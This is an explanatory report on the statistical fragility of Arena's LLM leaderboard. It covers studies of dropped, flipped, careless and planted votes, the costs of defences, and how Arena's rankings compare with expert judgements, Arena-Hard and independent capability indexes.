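Even if Arena treats every developer alike, some voters click without reading, and others may want a particular model to win. The harm they can do depends on how many votes it takes to change the ranking. Researchers have measured that number on ordinary Arena data, without assuming that anyone cheated.

### How few votes can decide first place

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for a small set of votes whose removal would change the top model. Removing two votes from a public set of 57,477 Arena votes swapped the top two models, both preview versions of GPT-4. The second-place model had lost both votes to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five.

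Trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, so the test uses a shortcut:

1. Fit the Bradley–Terry scores to all the votes.
2. Take the two models with the closest scores on either side of the boundary, such as first and second place.
3. Estimate how much the gap between them would change if each vote were missing.
4. Remove the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead, up to a chosen limit such as 1% of the data.
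5. Fit the scores again and see whether the order has changed.

The last step ensures that every change the test reports is real, but the third step is an approximation, so the test can miss a smaller set. The test took less than three minutes on a personal computer for about 50,000 votes.

Two votes can matter because the top scores were almost equal. Removing one vote changes a model's score by roughly

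174 × (predicted result − actual result) / Σ p(1 − p)

where p is the model's predicted chance of winning each of its battles. Suppose a model has 5,000 votes from fairly even battles, so that the sum is about 1,250. If it had a 90% chance of winning a battle that it lost, removing the loss raises its score by 0.125 points. Removing two such losses raises it by a quarter of a point. The margin of error on its score would be nearly ten points, so a lead of a quarter of a point was never good evidence that one model was better.

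The ranking on MT-Bench, a smaller test with 80 prepared questions and expert judges, was much harder to change. Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of its 3,355 votes, or 2.7%, to replace GPT-4 with Claude-v1 at the top. They suggest that the careful questions and expert judges helped. But GPT-4 may simply have had a bigger lead, since MT-Bench covered only six models, with about 1,100 votes each, and removing 92 of 1,100 votes shifts a model's score by tens of points.

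If removing a few votes changes which model ranks first, that isn't by itself a sign of bad voting. Removing 17 results from a set of 109,892 NBA games also changed the top team, and basketball scores don't depend on anyone's taste or attention.

### Sound intervals and fragile orders

A lead can be statistically significant and still depend on a small share of the votes. Suppose model A beats model B in 5,098 of 10,000 decisive votes. A has 196 more wins than losses, just enough to be significant at the usual 5% level. Removing 196 of A's wins, about 2% of the votes, would leave the two models tied.

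A lead that only just reaches significance is about 2√n out of n votes. With a million votes, that is 1,960 votes, or 0.2% of the total. The more votes there are, the smaller the share of bad ones that can reverse such a lead.

Confidence intervals account only for random variation, which rarely removes 196 votes that all favour the same model. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the Arena votes, the top model kept its place in 77 of 100 trials. In the other eight datasets they tested, the top model kept its place in every trial.

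They also repeated the worst-case test on ranks that allow ties between models with overlapping intervals. On the Arena data, it then took 29 removals to change which models shared first place. In Arena's web-development contest, removing 160 of 10,501 votes ended one model's sole lead. Ranks that allow ties are therefore harder to change, but a small, one-sided set of votes can still change them.

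If the votes are honest and independent, the interval is the better guide to whether a lead is real. The worst-case test is more useful when a small share of the votes may be bad and nobody knows which ones.

### Dropped, flipped and added votes

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extend the test to votes that someone reverses or adds. They estimate how each possible change would affect the top of the ranking, the order of all the models and the width of the confidence intervals. They then make the most damaging changes and refit the scores.

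The table gives the number of changes each team needed to replace the top model, team or player in the same seven datasets.

| Dataset | Results | Dropped (Huang and colleagues) | Dropped (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) | Flipped (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena text, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Arena text, LLM judge | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Arena images | about 29,850 | 28 | 50 | 25 |
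| Arena web development | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-Bench, expert votes | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 24 | 15 |
| Professional tennis | 278 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

Flipping votes often takes about half as many changes as dropping them, because each flip removes a win from one side and gives one to the other. Adding votes usually took more changes. Nine extra votes changed the leader in the Arena text data. For MT-Bench and Arena's image and web-development contests, the method found no set of added votes that changed the leader, even when it could add as many as 5% of the total.

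All these counts are upper limits. For web development, Oyarhoseini and colleagues dropped 179 votes where Huang and colleagues needed to drop only 18, so the newer search missed a much smaller set. A dataset may therefore be less robust than it appears in one of these tests.

The full ranking was much harder to change than first place. After Oyarhoseini and colleagues flipped the 30 Arena votes with the largest estimated effect, the old and new rankings still had a Kendall's τ of about 0.985. Kendall's τ measures how many pairs stay in the same order, so roughly 15 of the 2,016 pairs among the 64 models had swapped. Flipping 30 random votes had almost no effect.

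Swaps took 13 times as many vote changes on average when they had to be statistically clear, meaning that the two models' intervals no longer overlapped afterwards. At the boundary between 22nd and 23rd place in the Arena data, for example, the number of votes that had to be dropped rose from 2 to 19.

Removing a whole model changed the rankings far more. When the team deleted one influential model from the Arena data, along with the 6.2% of votes that involved it, 28 other models changed places and one moved ten places. Arena largely avoids this problem by still counting old votes that involve retired models.

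### Careless votes

Careless voters don't try to help any particular model. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, simulated them by replacing some of the same public Arena votes with random ones and tracking three models.

| Model | Original rank | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
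| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |

When 10% of votes were random, one model fell five places, another rose five and the third stayed where it was. This looks like noise, because random votes on average pull every win rate towards 50% without favouring any model. At that rate, a model that would otherwise win 60% of its battles wins 59%, and its rating lead shrinks from 70 points to 63.

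Careless votes therefore narrow the gaps between models and make close ranks less certain, but they shouldn't change the order systematically. The three models together appeared in fewer than 10% of the battles, so each had few votes and could move several places by chance. A leading model with tens of thousands of votes should move much less, unless its rivals are very close.

Nobody knows how many Arena votes are careless. Zhao and colleagues treated the original votes as correct, although some were presumably careless. They also point out that a careless vote can look just like a sincere vote on a question with no clear answer.

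To show this, they asked four computer science students to compare answers to open questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students had clear criteria and unlimited time. Their agreement on each criterion ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed poorly even when one answer came from GPT-3.5 and the other from the much stronger GPT-4o.

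Four students are a small sample, but if careful people disagree this much, Arena can't identify careless voters just by checking whether they disagree with others. Discarding every dissenting vote would also remove useful information. If people are split between two models' answers to a common kind of question, the models may be about equally good at answering it, and the scores should reflect that.

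A person's whole voting record is more informative than any one vote, since careful voters who disagree about individual answers tend to agree more about which models are better overall. But this works only for people who vote many times. Zhao and colleagues also suggest asking voters to explain their choices, and Huang and colleagues suggest asking how confident they are. Either question might make people think harder, but it would also slow voting, and a site that relies on unpaid visitors could lose many votes as a result.

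### Planted votes

Someone who wants a particular model to win can do more damage with fewer votes than careless voters can, because every planted vote pushes in the same direction. Arena hides the models' names, but several research teams have shown that a determined person can still work out which model wrote an answer.

In January 2025, two teams estimated the cost of planting votes, using copies of about 1.7 million past votes instead of the live site. Both teams had warned Arena several months earlier.

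*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), by a team from Google, Berkeley and other institutions that worked with Arena's developers, estimates that an attacker would need roughly a thousand planted votes to change the rankings. Moving a leading model up or down one place usually took fewer. Raising the second-place model to first took 696 votes, and raising the fifth-place model to first took 3,127. Models near the bottom had fewer genuine votes and were easier to move.

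The 696 votes took about 45,000 requests, because any one model appears in only a small share of battles. This helps Arena, which can limit requests and look for people who make unusually many.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a more efficient method that could improve a model's rank with only hundreds of votes. Larger gains took more votes. In their main simulation, 20,000 planted votes raised mid-table and weaker models by about ten places on average. Adding as many as 100,000 genuine votes at the same time reduced the gain by only about one place, so Arena can't rely on genuine votes to dilute planted ones quickly.

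Whether an attacker plants hundreds of votes or a thousand matters less than how much those votes change a model's rank. Very few planted votes can move a model up a place where scores are close together. One planted vote shifts the score of a model with 4,000 votes about ten times as far as that of a model with 40,000. New models are the most vulnerable to manipulation because they have few votes and Arena shows them more often.

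The most recent estimate comes from *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), which used a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes. Fewer than 2,000 planted votes were enough to raise a model two or three places, and 10,000 could raise some models by as many as 20. The number of votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset, so a larger leaderboard is somewhat safer. Arena's text ranking had over 9 million votes by late November 2026, but some of its specialised rankings are closer in size to the public set.

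Simulations show what planted votes could do, but there is no confirmed case of them changing a rank on the live site. In January 2025 Arena said it was not aware of any attempts to manipulate the ranking. An anonymous internet user has claimed to have rigged the ranking to win bets on which company's model would come first, but Arena disputed the claim and no public evidence confirms it. The lack of confirmed cases is only mildly reassuring, because a successful attempt would look much like ordinary voting.

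On 13 October 2024, Zhao and colleagues had a program submit 100 votes to the live site, and Arena's bot checks didn't stop it. They had it vote "tie" every time to limit the effect on the ranking. Outsiders couldn't see whether Arena filtered the votes out later.

### What the defences cost

No defence will stop someone who can pay enough real people to vote. The Google and Berkeley team therefore measures a defence by how much it adds to the price:

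cost = accounts needed × price of an account + actions × price of each action + set-up cost

Without defences, an attacker needs only one account and pays almost nothing per action, so the main cost is set-up, which the team estimated at $440. Logins and limits make the attacker use more accounts or pay more for each one, and bot checks make each action more expensive.

| Defence | Cost to honest voters | Results in tests | Use at Arena |
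|---|---|---|---|
| Login | Less anonymity | None reported | In preparation in January 2025 |
| Bot checks | Interruptions and puzzles | 100 automated votes got through | In use by late 2024 |
| Limits on requests or votes | Keen users have to stop | None reported | Daily limit on votes by late 2024 |
| Detecting unusual voters | Some false alarms | Caught crude attempts but missed careful ones | In use by late 2024 |
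| Adding noise to published scores | A less accurate ranking for every reader | Made careful attempts easier to detect | Not known |
| Discarding surprising votes | Genuine upsets no longer count | Cut gains from nine or ten places to six or seven | Not known |

Requiring a login makes it harder for one person to pose as hundreds, and most honest visitors already have an email address or phone number to log in with. But people may ask different questions when they are no longer anonymous. For example, a visitor may be unwilling to paste in a medical letter after giving her phone number. The prompts would then be less typical of what people want from a chatbot.

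Limits on requests work only if they are low enough to hinder attackers. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* suggests setting the limit at the median number of requests per user. That would affect up to half of honest users, including the regular visitors who supply many of the votes. A higher limit would spare most honest users and still be far below 45,000 requests.

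The team compared each person's votes with those expected from ordinary users, and flagged anyone whose record an ordinary user would produce less than 1% of the time. Even if the test works as intended, it will flag about one honest voter in 100, and people with unusual tastes more often. It was good at catching voters who behaved randomly when their favoured model was absent, but it could miss those who imitated ordinary users. Min and colleagues found that a modest change in the attackers' behaviour reduced the detection rate to 20% while preserving most of their favoured model's gain in rank.

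They also tested a filter that ignores who cast a vote and discards any vote that contradicts a confident prediction. At the strictest setting, it discarded a vote if the losing model had been expected to win more than 70% of the time. This reduced the effect of planted votes by about a third but would badly distort honest results. If A normally beats B 75% of the time, the filter discards all of B's wins, and A appears to win every battle. The filter would also make it harder for Arena to notice that an old score was wrong.

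Fleisig and colleagues proposed further defences in 2026, partly because some kinds of manipulation need no false votes. Someone could skew the mix of prompts or enter extra models, such as the near-identical copies that Hays and colleagues studied. One proposal gives more weight to wins by models that do well overall. In tests, the largest jump that adding models could produce fell from 15 places to 8, but the average possible gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. This weighting also changes the ranking even when nobody is cheating.

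Fleisig and colleagues also suggest grouping prompts, for example by language, and giving each group equal weight, so that flooding the site with one kind of prompt would have little effect. But a language with 500 votes would then count as much as English, which would make the scores noisier and change what they measure. They recommend verified logins as well, but did not try any of these defences on a live site.

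It is hard to tell which defences Arena uses now. The statuses in the table come from research papers published in 2024 and early 2025. An older LMArena policy mentions plans for statistical checks and optional logins, but Arena's April 2026 policy doesn't mention logins, bot checks or vote filters. Publishing the exact rules would help people avoid detection, but Arena could still publish how many votes it discards each month and how much that changes the scores.

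### A check before announcing a new leader

An operator can combine these tests into a routine check. The operator has information that outsiders lack, including when each vote arrived and which votes came from the same account or network.

1. Check whether the new leader's lead over second place is larger than its margin of error. If not, announce a tie and stop.
2. Run the data-dropping test and record how many votes it takes to remove the leader.
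3. Look at where those votes came from. Honest votes should come from many people over many days, so a cluster from a few accounts or a few hours needs investigating.
4. Fit the scores again without the most active voters, then without each day's votes in turn.
5. Replace a random 10% of the votes with coin tosses, repeat this 100 times, and count how often the leader stays first.
6. If the lead fails any of these tests, delay the announcement and collect more votes, preferably from battles between the top two models.

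Oyarhoseini and colleagues recommend cautious reporting, more data or a delay when a ranking is fragile. Huang and colleagues urge anyone using such a leaderboard to run their test before publishing results.

In late November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon would have failed at the first step. Its lead over Gemini 4 Argon was seven points, with a margin of error of about 11. If Carbon's battles were roughly even, removing about 85 of its 4,255 votes would have erased the lead. That is 2% of its own votes but about 0.001% of all votes in the text ranking, so the share of the total makes a close race look more alarming than it is.

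The operator shouldn't delete votes just because the data-dropping test finds them. The test selects the votes that most help the current leader, so deleting them would always favour its rival, even if every vote were honest. The operator should delete a vote only if there is separate evidence against it, such as signs of automation. It should also set the thresholds before seeing the results and apply them to every developer, so that it can't delay one company's new model while readily approving a customer's.

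## Comparing the ranking with other measures

Arena's ranking can summarise its votes accurately and still be a poor measure of anything else. The usual check is to compare it with measures that don't depend on those votes, such as expert judgements, benchmarks with known answers, or records of the results when people used a model for real tasks.

### What agreement can show

If Arena and a benchmark rank models in the same order, both are probably measuring something real, but it may be only general progress over time. Language models have improved at almost everything since 2023, so any sensible measure will rank Gemini 4 Carbon, first in Arena's text ranking, above LLaMA-13B, which is 426th of 427, and so would sorting the models from newest to oldest.

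Suppose that a model's Arena score and its benchmark score each combine a shared general ability with something of their own, such as appeal to voters in one case and skill at exams in the other. Across all models, general ability has a standard deviation of 100 points, and each separate part has one of 15. The correlation between the two scores is then

100² / (100² + 15²) = 0.98

Among the top twenty models, general ability might have a standard deviation of only 10 points. If the separate parts vary as much as before, the correlation falls to 10² / (10² + 15²), or 0.31. It falls even though neither measure has become worse, because these models are so close in general ability that the separate parts determine most of the order. Anyone choosing among current models is in this situation.

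Sampling error also lowers correlations, but not by much here. In the late-November text ranking, it accounts for about 13% of the variance in the top ten scores, judging by their published margins of error. Those scores could still correlate at about 0.93 with a perfect measure of what Arena's voters like. If an independent measure has a much lower correlation with them, it probably measures something else or has large errors of its own.

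### Crowd votes and expert judgements

The platform's builders made the first comparison with experts, which they report in *Chatbot Arena*. They took 160 random battles between GPT-4-Turbo and a weaker model, either Llama-2-13b or GPT-3.5-Turbo. Graduate students at Berkeley judged the same answers without knowing which model wrote them, checking facts with search engines and spending three to five minutes on each comparison.

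The crowd agreed with the experts 73% to 83% of the time, which the paper presented as evidence that the votes were of decent quality. But GPT-4-Turbo won most of these battles, so two people would often agree even if neither read the answers. If one randomly picks GPT-4-Turbo 81.2% of the time and the other randomly picks it 89.4% of the time, they agree in 0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106, or 75%, of cases. The table repeats this calculation for each pair of judges.

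| Judges compared | Agreement, Llama-2-13b battles | Expected by chance | Agreement, GPT-3.5-Turbo battles | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd and expert 1 | 72.8% | 75% | 73.8% | 67% |
| Crowd and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73% | 83.1% | 71% |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79% | 79.4% | 76% |

The chance figures are approximate because they treat every judgement as a choice of one answer. Still, the crowd's agreement with the experts ranged from two points below chance to 12 points above it, which is much weaker evidence than the headline figures appear to provide. The two experts didn't always do better, beating chance by only about four points on the GPT-3.5-Turbo battles.

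A ranking can be accurate even when people disagree about individual battles, as long as their mistakes cancel out. Here they largely did, because both the crowd and the experts put GPT-4-Turbo well ahead of Llama-2-13b, although the crowd understated its lead. Crowd voters gave it 81% of the battles, or a lead of about 254 points on Arena's scale, while the experts gave it 87% to 89%, or 329 to 370 points. *Chatbot Arena* attributes most of the disagreement between experts to prompts with no right answer, and most of the crowd's extra disagreement to careless mistakes and missed factual errors. Such mistakes would narrow the gap between the models' scores, as random votes do.

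The study paired models of very unequal strength, so it can't show whether voters and experts would agree about models 10 points apart. A voter who overlooks a wrong date may still notice that Llama-2-13b has misunderstood the question. When both answers come from leading models, the wrong date may be the only important difference between them.

Later studies suggest that agreement between voters and experts depends heavily on the task. *Can Large Models Fool the Eye?* (2025) used a similar design for an arena in which models animate dots to look like living figures. In 150 battles between OpenAI's o3 and two other models, voters agreed with two experts 84.3% to 88.7% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other about 95% of the time. Expertise adds little on this task because anyone can see whether the dots move like a person walking.

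In *Ideation Arena* (2026), 105 researchers compared research ideas written by language models. When at least two of them reviewed the same battle, they agreed about overall quality only 56.8% of the time. The paper also reports a Krippendorff's α of about 0.60, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If every vote had picked a winner and wins were evenly split, that α would mean about 80% agreement. The two figures are consistent only if many votes were ties and most disagreements were between a tie and a win. The researchers may therefore have picked opposite winners less often than the 56.8% figure suggests.

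Despite this, *Ideation Arena* reports that its ranking stayed stable when the mix of evaluators changed. An expert panel is therefore not necessarily more reliable than a crowd for judging individual answers, but either can produce a stable average.

It also helps to know how often people agree with themselves, because if a person reverses a tenth of their own choices, nobody else can be expected to match the first set perfectly. *SciArena* (2025), which has collected 20,832 votes on answers to scientific questions, asked its annotators to judge some examples again at least two weeks later. It also had a second expert in a similar field judge 400 examples.

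### Arena-Hard, an automatic substitute

Votes are slow to collect, so Arena's builders created Arena-Hard, the test that the Cohere-led team used in its training experiment, to predict them. The original version works like this, according to LMSYS (2024) and Codesota's *Arena-Hard*:

1. Take 200,000 prompts that visitors typed into Arena and convert each one into a vector.
2. Group similar vectors into topics, so that the test covers a wide range of subjects.
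3. Score the prompts on qualities such as complexity and the need for specialist knowledge, and select 500 good ones.
4. Have each model answer all 500.
5. Have an LLM judge, GPT-4-Turbo, compare each answer with one from a fixed opponent, the March 2023 version of GPT-4.

Using a fixed opponent, or anchor, greatly reduces the number of comparisons needed. With 22 models there are 231 possible pairs, but each model only has to be compared with the anchor.

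*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which introduced Arena-Hard, compared the test's results with Arena's ranking for hard English prompts and reported 98.6% agreement. This figure is a "confidence agreement", which concerns pairs of models that the rankings can tell apart with statistical confidence, though people often quote it as a correlation. The Spearman rank correlation was 96.7%. Arena-Hard also matched human votes better than two sets of 500 random Arena prompts did, so selecting the prompts carefully improved the match.

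Agreement was much weaker for newer models. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) ran the second version of Arena-Hard on 22 models, using each in turn as the anchor. This version has 500 difficult prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts. With DeepSeek-v3 as judge, the rankings had an average Kendall correlation of 0.48 with Arena's text ranking. The correlation was between 0.43 and 0.54 for 18 of the 22 anchors.

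The figures 0.48 and 98.6% are not directly comparable because they use different scales. A Kendall correlation of 0.48 means that 74% of pairs are in the same order in both lists and 26% are in the opposite order. Spearman's correlation uses the differences between ranks and usually gives a higher number for the same two lists. Confidence agreement largely excludes close pairs, which are the most likely to be in the wrong order.

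The table puts the results on common scales. The figures marked "about" are conversions that assume normally distributed scores.

| Comparison with Arena | Spearman | Kendall | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard, 2024 | 0.967 | about 0.84 | about 92% |
| Second version, best anchor (Qwen3 32B) | about 0.78 | 0.581 | 79% |
| Second version, average anchor | about 0.67 | 0.480 | 74% |
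| Second version, worst anchor (o3) | about 0.47 | 0.324 | 66% |

Agreement therefore fell substantially, but by less than the difference between 98.6% and 48%. The two studies also used different models, prompts and judges. The 2024 comparison used Arena's ranking for hard English prompts, while the 2026 one used its general text ranking. These differences make it impossible to tell how much of the fall comes from the models being closer together.

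The choice of anchor explains only part of the disagreement. The strongest model, o3, was the worst anchor because it beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts didn't show how the other models compared with each other. A mid-strength anchor avoids this problem. But when Don-Yehiya and colleagues had the same judge compare every pair of models directly, the anchored rankings had an average correlation of 0.90 with the resulting ranking. The judge's rankings were thus fairly consistent whichever anchor it used, and differed much more from the ranking by Arena's voters.

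Arena-Hard is also too small to separate models of similar strength. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that, to detect that one model beats another 55% of the time, a test needs 617 prompts on which the two models' results against the anchor differ. With o3 as the anchor, getting that many would take 1,372 prompts in total, nearly twice as many as Arena-Hard has.

### Why these comparisons can't validate Arena

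Arena-Hard takes its prompts from Arena and counts as successful if it reproduces Arena's ranking. A high correlation between the two rankings is good evidence that Arena-Hard can stand in for the votes, but it isn't evidence that the votes measure quality, because the comparison assumes that Arena's ranking is correct.

Shared errors can increase the agreement between a benchmark and the vote ranking. If voters and the benchmark's LLM judge both prefer long answers, both will reward a wordy model, and the benchmark will look more accurate because it shares the voters' bias. Style control can reduce this particular problem.

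Developers who train on the votes also need an outside test. Arena reports in a post on training image models that it used five million votes and explicit scoring criteria to raise the open model FLUX.2-dev to second place in the live text-to-image ranking. The rise shows that training made the model's pictures more appealing to Arena's voters, but not whether the pictures were better for other purposes.

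### Independent indexes of current models

Arena's text ranking and the main independent indexes differ on which companies have the leading current models. In Epoch AI's *Models*, the top ten on its Capabilities Index are six OpenAI models and four Anthropic models. The newest of these ten came out on 3 September 2026. Arena's text ranking of 22 November has no OpenAI model in its top 15. Judging by release dates, that top 15 includes only two of Epoch's ten, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1.

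Google's three Gemini 4 models, which lead Arena's list, explain little of this. Arena added the first of them on 30 September, so Epoch may not have tested them when it compiled its list. But Arena's voters also prefer older Claude models to newer ones. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 each appear twice in Arena's top 15, with different reasoning settings, while the later Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 don't appear. The order seems to be reversed in Epoch's list.

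Other tests also favour the newer model. When Anthropic released Opus 5 in July 2026, it went to the top of the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, with 61 points, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. In November, Artificial Analysis (2026) put OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra second and rated Gemini 4 Neon slightly above Gemini 4 Carbon. On Arena, Carbon was 15 points ahead of Neon, just more than the margin of error on the difference. (GPT-6.2 Astra may have been too new to have enough votes for Arena's list.)

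The indexes test different work from Arena. In June 2026, half the weight of the Artificial Analysis index came from three tests of multi-step tasks, such as working at a computer's command line or handling a bank's customers. The largest weight, 20%, went to GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks. Its Elo ratings come from the verdicts of a panel of LLM judges, so the index also depends partly on preferences.

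These disagreements could arise because Arena uses votes or because its visitors mostly make chat requests. Collecting votes on harder work helps separate the two explanations. In *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026), people submitted their own data and compared two complete analyses, with the models' names hidden. Over four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes on 12 models.

Claude Opus 5 ranked first on DSArena, 133 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8 completed the top six. None of these six models was in the top 15 of Arena's text ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked seventh on Arena in its high-reasoning setting, but a reasoning version of it ranked below all six on DSArena.

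So ordinary users prefer the newer models when the task is demanding enough, and much of the disagreement between Arena and the indexes probably comes from what Arena's visitors ask. Two models may write equally good letters about a broken boiler even if one is better at statistics. DSArena had far fewer voters and let each user choose one of the two models, so its exact scores deserve less weight than the overall pattern.

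### Votes against tests of fact

Tests of factual knowledge differ from a vote more than any other part of these indexes. AA-Omniscience, which made up 12% of the Artificial Analysis index in June, scores models on how often they answer correctly and how well they avoid giving a false answer when they can't. A voter can reward a correct answer, but has trouble rewarding a model for saying it doesn't know. Someone who asks how much notice a landlord must give may prefer a confident wrong figure to an honest "I'm not sure", because only the figure looks like an answer. A factual test has an answer key, so it counts the wrong figure as an error.

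A test with an answer key has the usual weaknesses of a static benchmark, so such tests and preference votes are more useful together. A model that ranks high with voters but often invents facts may be fine for drafting letters and risky for legal questions.

Sun and colleagues examined cases where appearance and correctness conflict. They had 500 of the comparisons assessed by three LLM judges, who agreed in 37 that one report had the better charts and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report in 15 of those 37 cases (40.5%), while the judges chose it 68% to 78% of the time.

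The judges had an advantage here because they had also decided which reports were more correct. With only 37 cases, the users' 40.5% has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, so users may have been indifferent to correctness rather than drawn to the worse analysis. But there is no sign that they favoured the sounder one. In one example, the user preferred the report with stronger charts, while all three judges chose the other report. Two judges praised their choice for not treating the absence of a significant difference as proof that two groups were the same, a mistake that many people without statistical training would miss.

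Across all 500 comparisons, each judge agreed with the users about two-thirds of the time. Rankings based on the judges' choices had Spearman correlations of 0.455 to 0.643 with the users' ranking. These correlations are similar to the converted figures for the second version of Arena-Hard, which suggests that LLM judges are a fairly rough substitute for people when comparing recent models. Users were more likely than the judges to pick reports with more charts and pages, while the judges tended to prefer reports that had taken more tool calls and produced more files. Neither set of preferences directly measures whether the reports' conclusions were right.

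### Chat and working software

Some older models score about the same as much newer ones in Arena's text ranking, though none of them leads it. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had 1503 points and Claude Fable 5.2 had 1502. Voters have separated older and newer models much more clearly in web development.

*WebDev Arena*, by Vichare, Angelopoulos and colleagues, describes Arena's web-development contest, in which two models each build a web application from a visitor's description and people vote on the results. On 5 June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led this ranking with 1567 points, according to Arena. Two weeks later, Claude Fable 5 had joined and led with 1654, according to a later copy of Arena's list. An 87-point gap implies that Fable 5 would win about 62% of decisive votes between the two. In the November text ranking, Fable 5 led Opus 4.7 by three points, which implies 50.4% of decisive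 votes.

The 87-point gap is only a rough estimate because the two scores come from lists two weeks apart, and in July Arena recalculated Fable 5's web-development score using only votes from 1 July onwards. Even half that gap would be far larger than the one in the text ranking.

Votes probably distinguish models better when voters can check the result. The subject of the prompts doesn't explain the difference, because Arena also ranks models on text prompts about software and IT, and Opus 4.7 was two points ahead of Fable 5 in that ranking in November. A voter in a text battle reads code or advice and has to guess whether it would work, while a voter in the web-development contest can click a button and see whether it works.

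### Rankings for hard, expert and specialist prompts

Arena publishes separate rankings for many kinds of text prompt. The table compares three of them, all from 22 November 2026. A dash means the model was outside the top 15.

| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts | Software and IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | 3 | 3 | 4 |
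| Muse Wonder (Max) | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Claude Fable 5 (High) | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 8 | 14 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 9 | 10 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 8 | 8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (Max) | – | – | 11 |
| GPT-6 Astra (Max) | – | – | 15 |

Fourteen models are in the top 15 for both all prompts and hard prompts, and their ranks have a Spearman correlation of 0.83. The 11 models in the top 15 for both all prompts and software prompts have a correlation of 0.87. Both figures overstate the agreement because they leave out any model that moved far enough to drop off one of the lists. The correlations also aren't an independent check, because the rankings share votes. Hard prompts supplied 48% of the votes in the text ranking, and software prompts supplied 33%.

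Li and colleagues introduced the hard-prompt ranking in 2024 because easy requests can hide differences between models. Their example was Llama 3 8B, a small model that did about as well as the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on English prompts but ranked much lower on hard ones. This pattern persisted in November 2026, when Llama 3 8B was 40 places below that version of GPT-4 on all prompts and 59 places below it in Arena's hard-prompt ranking.

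However, hard prompts don't separate the leading models any better. In Arena's ranking, the gap between first and 15th place is 34 points on all prompts, 31 on hard prompts and 22 on software prompts. Prompts that exposed the weaknesses of a small model in 2024 may now be easy for the best models, or voters may be unable to tell which of two expert-looking answers is right.

Claude Fable 5.2 is the clearest example of a model whose rank depends on the task. On Arena, it ranked eighth overall and 14th on hard prompts, but first in creative writing, with a four-point lead. Some of this variation could be luck, since the model had only 5,842 votes in the whole text ranking.

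A shortage of votes is an even bigger problem for the expert ranking, which Arena launched in November 2025. It covers the most specialised prompts, which according to Arena made up 5.5% of the total at the time, compared with about a third for hard prompts. Arena also added rankings for eight groups of occupations, including law, medicine and mathematics.

If 5.5% of Gemini 4 Carbon's 4,255 votes came from expert prompts, its expert score would rest on about 234 votes and have a margin of error of about 44 points. At the same share, the margin for Claude Opus 4.6, which has 84,109 total votes, would be about 10 points. A new model's place in the expert ranking is therefore close to meaningless for its first weeks, even though a lawyer or doctor may care most about expert prompts. The person voting on an expert prompt may also not be an expert, though people who write such prompts presumably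 know more about the subject than most visitors do.

Specialist arenas choose their voters. *SciArena* and *Ideation Arena* recruit researchers. Prolific's *Leaderboards* include HUMAINE, which ranks 27 models using more than 20,000 participants selected to represent different parts of the population. It also shows results for 22 demographic groups. Recruiting voters avoids relying on whoever visits a website, but it costs money, and paid participants may care less about the answer than people who need it.

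### Measuring what happens in agent sessions

Votes also become harder to collect as tasks grow longer. The average DSArena analysis took 12 minutes and produced a 13-page report. Its users cast 2,038 votes in four months, while Arena's web-development contest gained about 38,000 in two weeks in June. Few people will read two long reports closely before voting, and fewer will inspect all the steps behind them.

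On 4 June 2026, Arena launched Agent Arena, a ranking of models that work as agents, using tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Arena says the ranking draws on what people and models do during a session, including whether the user downloads the resulting files, expresses disapproval or has to try again, "rather than static benchmark scores or preference votes alone". On its methodology page, Arena explains that it chose this approach because agents take on a growing range of increasingly complex tasks.

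An agent has several parts besides its main model, such as helper models and the software that gives it tools. *Agent Arena*, the post that introduced the ranking, describes a statistical method for estimating each part's "net improvement", which is how much the choice of that part improves the results. The first ranking compared only main models, so that a good set of tools wouldn't make a mediocre model look strong.

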